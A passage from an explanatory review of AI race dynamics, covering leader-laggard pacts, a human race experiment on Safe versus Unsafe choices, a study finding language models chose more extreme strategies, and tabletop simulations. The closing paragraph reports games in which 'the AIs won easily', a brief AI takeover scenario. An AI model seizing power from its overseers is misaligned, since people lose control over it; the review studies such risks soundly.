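Other models describe possible trades between a leader and a laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side loses the benefit if it cheats. When the prize is large, though, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor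 too narrow. An American offer to share safety research or medical AI would fit this model better than export controls alone.

### What people do when they play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

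At the 60 percent setting, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe about 27. If one always chose Unsafe and the other always chose Safe, the first would expect about 49 and the second about 5. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma for players who never change course.

Many people still chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted in advance that a higher risk would make people more careful and that attitudes to risk would matter, but neither prediction held up. The odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had done so. People who were behind also took more risks, but despite the paper's title this result is shakier, since it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Both findings came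 from searching the data afterwards, though they fit the idea that rivals respond to each other's moves and that reassurance could help.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models used more extreme strategies than people did in the same game. This is a small reason for governments to be cautious about asking a model for advice in a real race.

Simulation games are richer but much less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Google and Baidu. Over several simulated years, they decide what to research, deploy, steal or regulate. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races were destabilising and that good outcomes usually needed international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these proved fragile. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal.

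The facilitators' observations partly reflected their own assumptions, however. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Someone other than the players had to decide that the block would have this effect. The participants were 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, who would not have to live with the results. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, which may influence how people play it.

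The success of a pause may also depend heavily on which country wants it. One participant in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises played a game in which a cautious and competent United States led the effort to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious country and had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. These are only two games, so they prove very little.
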